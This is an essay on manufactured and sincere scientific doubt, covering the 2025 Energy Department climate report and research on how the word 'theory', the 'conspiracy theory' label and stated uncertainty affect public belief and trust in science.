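The argument from uncertainty returned to federal policy in July 2025, when the US Energy Department published a report on greenhouse gases. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen the five researchers who wrote it, John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but argued that many climate models predict too much warming, that US records show no long-term increase in most kinds of extreme weather, and that extra carbon dioxide helps plants grow. They concluded that warming would probably do less economic damage than commonly believed, that aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good, and that American cuts alone would have an undetectably small effect on the climate.

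In September, more than 85 scientists, organized by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, responded with a review of over 400 pages. They accused the five of selecting favorable evidence and misrepresenting studies they cited. The National Academies reviewed the science separately and concluded that month that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases had grown stronger since 2009.

Some of the five authors' points are sound. Several recent models do predict too much warming, but climate scientists already knew this, and the UN's climate panel had allowed for it in its 2021 projections. The panel put the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at between 2.5 and 4 °C. One can argue that the true figure lies at the low end or somewhat below it. That would affect how much money is worth spending to prevent warming, but it would not show that the danger is negligible. The point about American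 cuts is weaker than it looks, because almost any country could say the same about its own cuts, and if they all acted on it, the warming would go ahead.

On the day the report appeared, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to withdraw its 2009 endangerment finding, the official judgment that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. Federal limits on emissions from cars and trucks depended on that finding, and the agency cited the five authors in support of its proposal. When it withdrew the finding in February 2026, however, it argued instead that the Clean Air Act does not authorize it to regulate vehicle emissions for the sake of the global climate. Whether the agency read the statute correctly is a separate question from whether the National Academies were right about the science or the climate models are reliable. Health and environmental groups challenged the withdrawal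 in court.

### Sincere doubt, manufactured doubt and the truth of the claim

A sincere skeptic wants to know whether a claim is true, and some evidence would change his mind, while someone who manufactures doubt wants the public to stay unsure, which more evidence for the claim makes harder.

Sincere and insincere doubt can sound identical, since both may come with calls for more research. One way to tell them apart is to look at what research the doubters fund. A company that wanted to know whether cigarettes cause cancer would have funded research on that question. Another sign is whether people say the same thing in private as in public, which internal documents are especially useful for checking. A third, less reliable sign is whether they raise the standard of proof every time somebody meets it. Honest people also defend a favorite opinion long after they should have given it up.

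One campaign can contain both honest and manufactured doubt. The virologists whom the tobacco council paid were mostly doing honest science, and the people who chose and advertised their work manufactured the doubt. Something similar may be true of the Energy Department's report. Several of its authors had made similar arguments for decades, and it would be unfair to call their doubts a pretense because a government found them convenient. That doesn't settle whether the officials who commissioned the report wanted to learn anything from it.

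Documents can mislead about motive too. The Cobb County case nearly went to a second trial because nobody could establish whether a letter had arrived before or after a vote. The board kept no minutes of its discussion, so Cooper had to judge its purpose largely from what members said years later. Private memos can also reflect their writers' interests. The man who wrote that doubt was the product was trying to persuade his colleagues to adopt a marketing plan, so he had reason to make it sound bold.

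Knowing a speaker's motive doesn't tell us whether he is right. Bryan was sincere but wrong about evolution. Tobacco companies had bad reasons for funding research on radon, but radon does cause lung cancer. The critics have motives too. The NCSE and the ACLU campaign for the side they describe, and Proctor testifies for his, but that doesn't refute their claims either.

Motive matters when people rely on evidence that someone else selected. Suppose a man shows a video of a coin landing heads ten times in a row. If he filmed only those ten tosses, the coin is probably biased. If he made hundreds of separate videos and chose the best one, the ten heads are very weak evidence of bias, even though every toss is genuine. Learning that a speaker wants a particular answer is therefore a reason to look for the evidence he left out. In the tobacco case, that evidence was other people's studies of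 smoking and cancer.

The documents also come from an unusual group of organizations. The public can read the cigarette companies' files because American states and smokers sued the companies and won access in the 1990s. Proctor found about 1,500 trade associations that worked to defend some substance against claims that it was harmful, and most of them have never had to open their archives. Some may have run campaigns that nobody discovered. Others may have honestly doubted a danger and been right, so there was no scandal for historians to investigate. We therefore can't use the archives to estimate what share of the doubt expressed by companies is manufactured, and critics have no figure to support the assumption that the next company must be lying because the tobacco companies lied.

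## Surveys and classroom trials on the word "theory"

The judge in the Cobb County case accepted that the word "theory" on the textbook sticker made evolution sound like a hunch. Researchers can test whether the word has this effect. If the word itself causes disbelief, people should believe a finding less when someone calls it a theory, and more once they learn what scientists mean by the term.

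### How science graduates define "theory"

Teachers would have to do most of the explaining, and many of them start out with the everyday meaning themselves. *It’s just a theory* (2013) reports a survey of 189 science graduates who entered teacher training at an English university between 2005 and 2009. They defined four words in their own terms, without textbooks or phones, before the course reached the subject. The most common kinds of answer were these:

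| Word | Definition, with the share of graduates who gave it |
|---|---|
| Theory | An unproven idea (29.1%); an explanatory system of ideas (24.9%) |
| Fact | Something true, proven or real (65.6%); evidence or verified information (24.3%) |
| Law | A rule or generalization about nature (30.2%); something proven without exceptions or doubt (24.9%); a rule for society (20.6%) |
| Hypothesis | A testable idea or prediction (33.3%); a prediction based on evidence (25.3%); a guess or educated guess (13.8%) |

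When asked about scientific laws, a fifth of these future science teachers described legislation. Among the future biology teachers, who would be teaching evolution, 34.4% called a theory an unproven idea. Of the future physics teachers, 11% thought of theories as evidence-backed ideas that had not yet become laws.

The figures are rough. "An idea that has not been proven" appears among the examples of *explanatory* definitions, so there was an error in the sorting or the printing. "Unproven" is also ambiguous, since a graduate who agrees with Carroll that scientists never prove anything could use the same words as one who thinks theories are guesses. The survey also did not measure whether the graduates accepted evolution. Most of the biologists probably did, which would mean that a person can define "theory" badly and still accept the theory of evolution.

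### Poll questions that change the answer

The General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, asks whether the statement "human beings, as we know them today, developed from earlier species of animals" is true. In 2012, half of the respondents heard that statement alone, and the other half heard it preceded by "according to the theory of evolution." The National Science Board's *Science and Technology* (2018) reports that 48% answered "true" to the first version and 72% to the second.

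Respondents were randomly assigned to hear one version or the other, so the two halves should have held much the same views. At least 24% of Americans, give or take sampling error, would therefore say "true" to the second sentence but not to the first. They make up nearly half of the 52% who did not say "true" to the first sentence.

These people know what the theory says but do not accept it. The plain question is about what happened in the past, while the longer one is about what a theory says happened. A person can answer the longer one correctly without accepting the theory, just as an atheist can correctly answer a question about what Genesis says. A low score on the plain question is therefore poor evidence that Americans have never learned what evolution is.

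More people answered "true" when they heard the preface, which contains the word "theory". That doesn't show the word is harmless, because the preface also changed the question. A similar test on the Big Bang left the word out and had nearly the same effect. In that test, 39% agreed that the universe began with a big explosion, and 60% agreed when the sentence began "according to astronomers". The increase seems to come from naming a source.

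The preface might give the answer away, since people with little knowledge could guess that the theory of evolution involves evolving. The National Science Board raised this possibility and checked how well each version tracked the rest of a nine-question science quiz. People who got the prefaced question right scored about 1.7 points higher on the quiz than people who got it wrong, while the gap for the plain question was only 1.1 points. The prefaced version is thus a better measure of science knowledge, although some people may still have guessed the answer from the preface.

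The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues at the Cultural Cognition Project got a similar increase from the same preface, from 55% to 81%. They say that it removed the difference between religious and nonreligious respondents. In *Constructing an “Ordinary climate science intelligence” assessment*, they suggest this is because religious people no longer have to choose between expressing their identity and showing that they know the science. The project's further claim that saying one believes in evolution has no measurable correlation with understanding it is probably too strong. A survey of 1,100 Americans that measured knowledge of evolution in detail found that people who knew more were more accepting of it, even after controlling for religion and politics.

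Other wording changes suggest what people are objecting to. In 2016, 52% agreed that humans developed from earlier species, but 74% agreed when the question was about elephants. Biologists explain both with the same theory, so if people doubted evolution mainly because they thought it was a guess, they should have doubted elephant evolution about as much. But the result may depend on the animal. According to Scientific American's *How Many Creationists Are There in America?*, Pew found no such difference between a question about humans and one about "animals".

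Pew Research Center (2019) also tested whether the timing of a question about God's role affected answers about evolution. When that question came separately, 31% of Americans rejected evolution, compared with 18% when they could say at once that humans had evolved with God's involvement. Sociologist John Evans reached a compatible conclusion from survey data in *Empirical Tests of Knowledge and Belief Conflict for the Religious Public* (2018). He writes that no American religious group is in general conflict with science over how we know things, but most Christian groups disagree with it to some degree about human origins.

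The National Science Board, which publishes the foundation's survey results, left the evolution and Big Bang questions out of its 2010 report. Its officials told reporters that the questions were "flawed indicators of scientific knowledge", according to Physics Today's *A fresh look required for S&T indicators survey* (2010). Jon Miller, who had devised the evolution question, was among the critics of the omission. NCSE's *Evolution in Science and Engineering Indicators 2014* reports that the board eventually admitted a mistake and resumed discussing the results, though it still doesn't count the two questions toward its measure of scientific literacy. That seems a sensible compromise, since acceptance of evolution is worth measuring but should not be treated as a test of knowledge.

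### A trial in introductory biology

A survey can show that people know a theory without accepting it, but it can't show whether teaching them what a theory is would change their minds. *Teaching nature of science in introductory biology* (Sloane, Wheeler and Manson, 2023) tested this in two large sections of the same course at a public university in the mid-Atlantic United States in spring 2019. Both sections had the same instructor and similar material on evolution. One section spent 60 minutes, spread over the first three classes, on the nature of science, meaning how scientists gain knowledge and what kinds of knowledge they produce. The other spent that hour on more lecturing about the day's topic. Students chose their own sections, so the groups were not random, but they began with almost identical attitudes.

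Students clearly learned from the hour what it means to call evolution a theory. One exam question was why evolution is a scientific theory, and the right answer was that it provides a comprehensive explanation for natural patterns. In the section with the special lessons, 149 of 153 students (97.4%) chose it, against 94 of 147 (63.9%) in the other. These figures cover only the students who let the researchers use their exam answers, about half of those who took the surveys. Both sections also wrote a short essay on the question "Is evolution just a theory?", and the researchers counted how many of seven sound points each student made. The average was 2.14 with the lessons and 1.73 without. Students in the two sections were about equally likely to make mistakes such as writing that scientists had "proven" a hypothesis.

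Learning the scientific meaning of "theory", however, made no detectable difference to students' average acceptance of evolution. On a 20-question survey scored out of 100, the average rose from 83.64 to 87.54 over about four weeks in the section with the lessons, and from 83.60 to 87.39 in the comparison section. The gains differed by about a tenth of a point.

Neither of the two exceptions that Sloane and colleagues emphasize is convincing. The first is that women gained more than men in the section with the lessons (4.54 points against 1.93) but not in the comparison section (3.83 against 4.05). That gap arose mostly because men gained less with the lessons than without them. The second is that students who already accepted evolution strongly finished 1.66 points higher with the lessons than without. They had also started 1.23 points higher, so the difference in gains was less than half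 a point. Sloane and colleagues describe such effects as large, apparently because their paper prints figures close to the standard deviation of the scores where the effect sizes should be. The whole rise of 3.9 points is about a third of a standard deviation.

Oddly, students in the comparison section who accepted evolution more strongly were somewhat less likely to get the exam question right (a correlation of about −0.28). Perhaps they felt no need to think about why evolution counts as a theory. Students could accept evolution without knowing the definition of a theory, or the reverse.

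An important weakness of the trial is that it included few doubters. About three quarters of the students scored above 76 at the start, so most had little room to improve, and a class of skeptics might respond differently. Sloane and colleagues mention an earlier study of high school students in Chile, in which acceptance of evolution rose only among those who had lessons on the nature of science. Several surveys have found that students who understand the nature of science better tend to accept evolution more, but these students may differ from others in many other ways.

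There is better evidence for teaching evolution itself. *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom* compares students a year apart who learned different amounts about evolution because American states expanded or cut it in their science standards at different times. More coverage raised students' knowledge and made them more likely to believe in evolution as adults, without making them less religious. Teaching evolution may also explain why both sections of the biology course improved, since both spent the first weeks of term on natural selection and the evidence for evolution. The trial can't confirm this because it had no group that skipped the subject. But the results fit Braterman's advice to start with the evidence and explain the word "theory" afterwards.

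### The "conspiracy theory" label

To test whether a label makes people disbelieve a claim, an experimenter has to change the label and keep the claim the same. Psychologists have done this with "conspiracy theory", a far more insulting term than "theory". If even that term doesn't reduce belief, "theory" by itself is unlikely to reduce it much.

Wood ran two such experiments online with American adults in *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy*. In the first, 150 people rated how likely various claims were on a scale from 1 to 5. Some claims were speculative, such as a government staging terrorist attacks on its own soil, and others described real episodes from American history, such as secret mind-control experiments. About half the participants saw the claims called "ideas", and the rest saw them called "conspiracy theories". The speculative claims averaged 2.46 under either label. The real episodes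 averaged 3.23 as ideas and 3.34 as conspiracy theories, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

People may already have made up their minds about those claims, so for the second experiment Wood invented a Canadian political scandal and described it in a mock news article. The headline used either "corruption allegations" or "conspiracy theories", and the rest of the article was identical. The 802 participants rated the accusations from 1 to 7 on how likely, plausible and convincing they were, among other qualities. The averages were 4.89 for allegations and 4.81 for conspiracy theories, which again was not a significant difference. The experiment was probably large enough to detect even a small effect.

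The result surprised him. He suggests that the label may have some appeal because films and games often make heroes of people who uncover conspiracies, or that politicians may have weakened it by applying it to ordinary suspicions.

Douglas, van Prooijen and Sutton (2021), in *Is the label "conspiracy theory" a cause or a consequence of disbelief*, repeated the first experiment with 170 people and again found no convincing effect of the label on belief. Of the participants who read about "ideas", 42 later misremembered them as "conspiracy theories", and only one person made the opposite mistake. Excluding these people from the analysis did not reveal an effect either.

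The same researchers then tested whether disbelief leads people to use the label. They gave people pairs of claims, one less believable than the other, and asked how far each was a conspiracy theory. In one pair, the US government had deliberately caused either the 9/11 attacks or the 2004 Asian tsunami. In another, either North Korea had hijacked a missing Malaysian airliner or a black hole had swallowed it. People applied the label more readily to the less believable claims. Douglas and colleagues conclude that disbelief leads people to use the label, more than the label leads people to disbelieve. Black holes and man-made tsunamis may simply be better examples of what "conspiracy theory" means. Still, when the researchers asked 199 students about a fixed list of claims, those who disbelieved the claims were also slightly more inclined to use the label.

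"Only a theory" could work the same way. Marjorie Rogers was a biblical creationist before she asked Cobb County for a warning in its textbooks, so the word "theory" probably didn't put her off evolution. Someone like her uses the phrase to express a doubt she already has, and correcting her definition would not remove that doubt.

A later survey asked 1,000 American adults about the assassination of John F. Kennedy and got a different result. One group rated the statement that people other than Lee Harvey Oswald were involved. A second group read that this "conspiracy theory" was justified, with the term in quotation marks. A third read that the "unjustified belief" in other participants was "just another conspiracy theory". On a scale from 0 to 10, support for the idea that Oswald had help averaged 6.25 in the first group, 6.22 in the second and 4.78 in the third.

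The third wording changed too much at once to isolate the effect of the label. It described the belief as unjustified, added "just another", and reversed the question, so that agreeing now meant *rejecting* a conspiracy. Someone with no real opinion who sets the slider at 6 whatever the statement says would score 6 in the first group but 4 in the third. Some of the drop could come from this habit alone. The researchers say they cannot be sure why people responded differently.

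Their criticism of how other scholars use Wood's result is stronger. Wood measured belief in an anonymous survey, but a label might also make people stop defending a claim in public, for fear of ridicule, even if they still believe it. Reading a single sentence on a screen may also have less effect than hearing the same phrase for years from politicians and friends. Douglas and colleagues accept the point about repetition, and they note that another label, "fake news", seems to immediately change what people think is true.

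### The missing experiment

No large published experiment appears to have directly tested how the word "theory" affects belief in evolution or any other established finding. The General Social Survey test comes close but changes the question along with the wording. A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could describe plate tectonics to one group and "the theory of plate tectonics" to another, keep everything else the same, and ask both groups how likely it is to be true. A third group could read that it is "only a theory", which would separate the effect of "theory" from that of the dismissive "only".

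Researchers have tested the effect of another scientific word, "experiment", in a survey of more than 1,900 people. Some read a description of how to evaluate education reforms before introducing them widely, and others read the same description with the phrase "with experiments" added. The added phrase made no difference to overall support. This is mildly reassuring about scientific vocabulary, but "experiment" is not very comparable to "theory" because it doesn't mean "guess" in everyday speech.

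The word "theory" might do more harm to an unfamiliar finding, because listeners would have little else to judge it by. The label made no difference to Wood's Canadian scandal, which was also unfamiliar, but a political accusation already invites suspicion, unlike most scientific findings. The most direct evidence about "theory" in a classroom is still the testimony of Wes McCoy, the Cobb County teacher whose students cited the sticker against evolution. He had no class without stickers for comparison, and some of those students may have rejected evolution before they saw the sticker.

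## Experiments on telling the public how uncertain a finding is

In 2000, an ExxonMobil advertisement presented a field with known error ranges as "Unsettled Science". Scientists can prevent this use of their error ranges by never mentioning them, and many also fear that admitting uncertainty makes them look incompetent. But leaving out the uncertainty misleads people, who may resent it if the finding later changes. Researchers have tested these worries by giving some people a finding with a statement of its uncertainty and others the same finding without one.

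### A range or a vague sentence

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of admitting uncertainty in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. The unemployment text gave an estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. Some readers saw only that figure. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". Instead of a range, a third group read that "there is some uncertainty around this estimate, it could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who had written the report.

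Adding either a range or a vague sentence made the number seem more uncertain, but only the vague sentence clearly reduced trust. It lowered trust in the number by a full point on a seven-point scale and trust in the writers by about a third of a point. The range made so little difference to either kind of trust that chance could explain it.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries between March and May 2020. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who catch COVID-19 need hospital care. Some also saw a range, from 10% to 34%, and others saw nearly the same vague sentence as before.

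| Experiment | Rating from 1 to 7 | No uncertainty stated | Range | Vague sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, first experiment | Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| | Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | Trust in the number | 4.28 | 4.13 | 4.02 |
| | Trust in the people who produced it | 4.67 | 4.61 | 4.55 |

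Kerr and colleagues had enough participants to detect that even the range lowered trust in the number, though by only 0.15 of a point. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced the number, while the vague sentence slightly lowered trust in both the number and those people.

The hospital figure described the present, and people may accept uncertainty more readily in a forecast. Kerr and colleagues ran a second study with 2,309 people in Britain in May 2020. Half read that about 555 people a day had died of COVID-19 in the past week (range 439 to 698), and half read a forecast of about 591 a day for the coming week (range 371 to 1,081). As before, some readers got no range and others got the vague sentence instead. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number from 4.12 to 3.76, but the range did not lower it (4.23), and neither affected trust in the source. Readers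 trusted the forecast about as much as the current figure.

Vague sentences may do worse because they don't show how large the error could be. The range for unemployment extended less than 5% to either side of the estimate, but someone who reads only that the figure could be "somewhat higher or lower" may suspect a much larger error and reasonably trust the number less. If so, a range should lose most of its advantage when it is very wide. The hospital figure fits this explanation, since the top of its range was twice the estimate and the range did only slightly better than the sentence.

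Other results don't fit so well. In their third experiment, van der Bles and colleagues told readers that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. This very wide range barely affected trust in the number. In their second experiment, they halved and doubled the range around the unemployment total, which made no clear difference to how uncertain readers thought the total was. Readers seem to notice that there is a range without paying much attention to the numbers in it.

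They had some excuse, because the width of a range means little by itself. From the same data, a statistician can calculate a 68% interval about half as wide as the usual 95% interval, or a 99.99% interval about twice as wide. (Van der Bles and colleagues used ranges of these sizes, although their paper swaps the two confidence levels.) A reader who doesn't know the confidence level can't tell whether a range is wide because the estimate is imprecise or because the statistician chose a high confidence level.

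Small changes in format sometimes affected how much readers trusted a number. Writing "116,000 (±99,000)" gives readers the same interval as "range between 17,000 and 215,000", but it lowered trust in the number by about half a point. In the fourth experiment, on migration to Britain, the ± format caused no clear loss of trust, so the earlier result may have been due to chance. Compared with the bare figure, "an estimated 116,000" had no effect, even on how uncertain readers thought the number was, so journalists who add "estimated" probably aren't conveying the uncertainty they intend to.

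Across all four experiments, the vague sentence lowered trust in the number by about 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. The range lowered them by 0.15 and 0.03.

### When trust should fall

On 15 October 2019, van der Bles and colleagues ran an experiment on the live BBC News website, in an article reporting that British unemployment had unexpectedly risen from 3.8% to 3.9%. Some visitors saw the bare figure, others "an estimated 3.9%", and others "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Of these visitors, 1,531 answered a short survey. The range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain, raising its average uncertainty rating from 3.31 to 3.56 out of 7, but did not detectably reduce trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

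This test was more realistic than an online panel, but not a demanding one. The readers who chose to answer already trusted the statisticians, at 5.28 out of 7, and none of them saw the kind of vague sentence that had lowered trust in the other experiments.

The range also included the previous figure, 3.8%, so unemployment might not have risen. A reader who understood the range had reason to doubt the article's report of a rise, but the survey did not measure whether people still believed it. They may have trusted the statisticians and learned something about sampling error, or they may have skipped the range in parentheses.

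In Kerr and colleagues' British study, readers likewise rated the current death figure as equally uncertain with the range (3.70) and without it (3.72). If the range didn't make the figure seem more uncertain, it could hardly have reduced their trust. Van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge that people who had never considered that an official figure might be wrong are right to trust it somewhat less once they find out. Unchanged trust reassures scientists who are afraid to be candid about uncertainty, but it isn't evidence that the public has understood it.

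### What "very likely" means to readers

Scientists often use words such as "likely" in place of numbers. The UN's climate panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), defines these words numerically. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "very unlikely" at most 10%.

Few readers interpret the words that way. In a study published in 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and three colleagues showed people in 24 countries sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. People's answers were generally closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their answers came closer to the official meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the word in the sentence, so a table of definitions elsewhere in the report is a poor substitute.

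Reading everything as closer to 50% makes strong findings seem weaker and unlikely dangers seem more likely. Someone who takes "very likely" to mean 70% thinks there is a 30% chance that the statement is wrong, when the panel allows at most 10%. Someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 30% thinks the danger is at least three times as likely as the panel described.

People's interpretation of the panel's terms was also strongly linked to their ideology and their beliefs about climate change, according to research cited in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025). Numbers don't entirely prevent this. When people were given a numerical range about climate change or gun laws, they differed over which part of the range was most probable, in line with what they already believed.

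### A bounded forecast and an unbounded one

Giving a range can sometimes increase trust. Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019), in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists’ predictions*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults. Some read that global warming would raise the oceans by about four feet. Others read the same forecast with the addition that "it could be as little as one foot or as much as seven feet" (quoted in a blog post about the study, *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*). Those who read both limits trusted scientists more and considered sea level rise a more serious problem.

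Howe and colleagues also tested a version with only the worst case, seven feet, and it did not produce the same gain. People seem to have responded to hearing both limits, perhaps because a scientist who mentions the mild possibility sounds less like a campaigner. The seven-foot figure alone might have explained the gain, since *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions* reviews earlier experiments in which a range made a risk seem larger than a single number did and people treated the upper limit as the most reliable figure.

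Half of the respondents also read a statement about storms, which included the sentence "Storm surge could make the impacts of sea level rise worse in unpredictable ways" (Stanford News, 2019). This admission cancelled the benefit of the range. Stanford News reports a shortfall of 4.9 percentage points compared with people who had read only the single estimate. With 1,174 people spread over several versions, a gap of that size could well be chance, so it is safer to conclude that the gain disappeared than that the admission did harm.

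Howe has suggested that scientists might highlight uncertainty with predictable limits and avoid overwhelming the public with factors that nobody can quantify. That is risky advice if the unquantified factor is the bigger one. Storm surge causes much of the damage when the sea rises, so a town that planned for a rise of one to seven feet but ignored storm surge would be badly prepared. Besides admitting ignorance, the storm statement introduced a second danger that the other readers had not heard about. We can't tell from the experiment whether people disliked the uncertainty or just found the longer message less clear.

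It is harder to explain why a range raised trust here but had no effect on it, or slightly reduced it, in the British experiments. The wording each range was compared with is a more promising explanation than whether the figure concerned the future, since the sea-level and COVID-19 death figures were both forecasts. A range may raise trust when it replaces an overconfident statement but not when it replaces a modest one. Howe and colleagues' comparison group read that warming "will cause" a rise of about four feet, which sounds too confident for a forecast of that kind, while Kerr and colleagues' comparison group read that deaths were "expected to be about" 591 a day.

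### Projections that later change

Early in the pandemic, epidemiologists published projections that they expected to revise within weeks. In May and June 2020, Kreps and Kriner ran five survey experiments on such projections with more than 6,000 Americans. Their paper, *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020), reports that emphasizing the uncertainty can erode trust in some contexts. Kerr and colleagues describe what appears to be one of these experiments, in which people who saw a range for the number of future deaths expressed less trust in scientists in general than people who saw a single number.

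Kerr and colleagues found no such loss when they showed people in Britain a range of forecast deaths in the same spring. But they asked about the people who produced the number, not scientists in general. American arguments about the pandemic were also unusually partisan. In another survey experiment, adding confidence intervals to a graph of projected deaths made no difference to how reliable people thought the projection was.

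Kreps and Kriner also tested a message that resembles "it's only a model" more closely than an error range does. Some participants read that governors had "questioned the accuracy" of COVID-19 models. Criticism from Democratic governors reduced support for science, while criticism from Republican governors had little effect. *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust* (Dolan, 2020) reports that a real quotation from New York's Democratic governor, Andrew Cuomo, playing down the forecasts, reduced support for using the models by 13%. Kriner's explanation is that people expected Republicans to criticize the models and so learned nothing when they did, while a Democrat's doubt was more surprising and therefore more informative. If so, the public responded fairly sensibly, although a governor's opinion is weak evidence about an epidemiological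 model, whatever the governor's party.

Playing down the uncertainty won more support at first. But reading that scientists had reversed a projection could cancel some of that gain or even reduce people's trust in science. Scientists therefore have some reason to sound certain if they care only about how people behave in the short term, but less reason if they will have to address the public again later.

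Experiments with announcements about COVID-19 vaccines suggest the same. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* reports a trial in which people read an announcement that gave either a single figure for a vaccine's effectiveness or a cautiously worded range with an explanation of why it was uncertain. They were then given conflicting information. The paper concludes that expressing certainty can help at first but does damage later if the evidence did not justify it. The range, the cautious wording and the explanation were tested together, so the trial cannot show which of them helped.

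In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues gave 800 people a fictitious statement from a health authority that a new vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. In some versions, the authority admitted that it was uncertain. When the finding changed, the authority lost less trust if it had admitted this. In a third experiment, run in two stages with 2,165 people in December 2020, reporting a confidence interval did little harm at the start, and the researchers likewise advise governments to state their uncertainty.

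Suppose an epidemiologist forecasts 591 deaths a day and the true figure turns out to be 900. She appears to have been wrong if she gave only the single number, but not if she also gave a range of 371 to 1,081, which includes the outcome. But a range protects her reputation only if the outcome falls inside it, and she can always make it wider. A range of 0 to 10,000 would almost certainly include the outcome, but it would be no use to a hospital. We have to judge the honesty of a range by how often such ranges contain the true figure, not by how well the forecaster's reputation survives.

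Kreps thinks scientists should tell people that models simplify reality and are a best estimate with many moving parts. In *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), who work for the Canadian government, advise health officials to emphasize the positive side of uncertainty where they can, for instance when it reflects a growing body of evidence, though this is fair only if the evidence is in fact growing.

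### Error ranges and disagreeing experts

Most of these experiments tested technical uncertainty, which a scientist can state as a range. Expert disagreement appears to be more damaging. A 2020 review sorted 48 experiments by the kind of uncertainty they described. Most of the harmful effects on credibility and belief came from experiments that presented scientists as disagreeing, and disagreement never had a positive effect. Error ranges and probabilities had either positive effects or none.

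In their earlier review, van der Bles and colleagues describe an experiment with news stories about climate science. Stories that included disagreeing experts made the science seem more uncertain, while stories that put a new finding in context made it seem less so. However, stressing the uncertainties of nanotechnology did not noticeably change people's general beliefs about how uncertain scientific evidence is.

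This reaction is reasonable. If half the experts reject the method behind a calculation, readers should lose more confidence in the answer than they would from seeing an error range alone. But they lose too much when a journalist or a company makes a few dissenters look like half the field.

Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) complicate the 2020 review in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, which combined the results of 43 articles. Admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility, by 0.09 standard deviations. Disagreement and technical uncertainty had no clear effect on credibility, but both made people's attitudes slightly less favorable by similar amounts (0.12 and 0.15 standard deviations, respectively), so technical uncertainty did have a negative effect after all.

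The two reviews may conflict partly because of their methods. A reviewer who only notes which experiments found an effect will miss one that is too small for any single experiment to detect. For example, van der Bles and colleagues found that a range next to an estimate did not significantly reduce trust in the number in any of their four experiments, but did when they pooled the results. The two reviews also grouped the experiments differently and may have drawn on different ones. All of Guo and colleagues' averages are small enough that an individual message could easily have the opposite effect.

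The best current estimate is that communicating uncertainty has no overall effect on trust in the source. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies, 23 of which had found no effect individually. It also found a fault in many of the comparison texts, some of which claimed certainty while others only left uncertainty out. The sea-level study suggests that this difference can determine whether admitting uncertainty appears to help. Only seven studies were free of major faults, and these showed no overall effect either. Most of the studies also used invented communicators, in whom participants had little existing trust to lose.

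### Readers who doubt the finding already

Even if admitting uncertainty has no effect on average, it could affect people in opposite ways. Dries, McDowell and colleagues tested this possibility. In September 2023 they asked about 600 Americans whether COVID-19 vaccines were safe. They then told participants either that the vaccines were linked to Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the face, or that they were not. They also told some participants that the evidence was uncertain, and why. A second study with 1,001 people did the same for changes in extreme weather.

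Admitting uncertainty made people trust the evidence and its source less when the evidence agreed with what they already believed, and more when it contradicted their beliefs. This pattern held for people on both sides of each dispute, not only for vaccine skeptics or climate skeptics.

This could explain many of the null results, because a sample with equal numbers of believers and doubters would show no average effect. It also fits earlier research in which Republicans thought better of climate scientists who gave a 90% interval than of those who gave only a mean. But van der Bles and colleagues did not find this pattern in their migration experiment. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less, but a range or a vague sentence affected them no differently from anyone else. Dries and colleagues suggest that the messages in those experiments were not controversial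 enough, which is plausible because a net migration figure of 101,000 does not obviously contradict either side's opinion of immigration.

The result is encouraging, up to a point, for anyone answering an "only a theory" dismissal, because the doubters they want to reach respond well to candor. But doubters may like the admission of uncertainty because it leaves them room to go on doubting. They may respect scientists more for admitting they could be wrong without moving any closer to the scientists' conclusion. Dries and colleagues found that the effects on trust were apparently independent of the effects on people's beliefs.

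Readers also differ in whether they find a news story more or less credible when it mentions scientific uncertainty. *Too sure or not sure enough?* (Strydhorst and Landrum, 2026), an American experiment on reports about brain imaging, suggests that trust may depend on whether scientists express as much uncertainty as knowledgeable readers are willing to tolerate. A public announcement reaches all these readers, so no wording will suit everyone.

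### What one reading of one text leaves out

Trust is easy to measure on a seven-point scale, but a scientist may care more about whether people act, and the message people trust more can be less persuasive. In one experiment on nuclear power, people rated a persuasive message as less trustworthy than a balanced one that included the uncertainties, but the persuasive message left them more supportive of nuclear power. Which message worked better therefore depends on whether the goal was trust or support. In a similar comparison of messages about vaccines, the type of message made no difference to whether people intended to get vaccinated.

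Uncertain wording can also keep a finding from reaching people. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, found that people share scientific findings less when the wording is uncertain. A survey experiment can't measure this loss of readers because every participant has to read the message.

Researchers also don't agree on what to measure. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) examined 58 studies and found 68 different measures of uncertainty. Two experiments can get different results even if the public reacts the same way, because one asks how certain a number is and the other asks how uncertain the reader feels.

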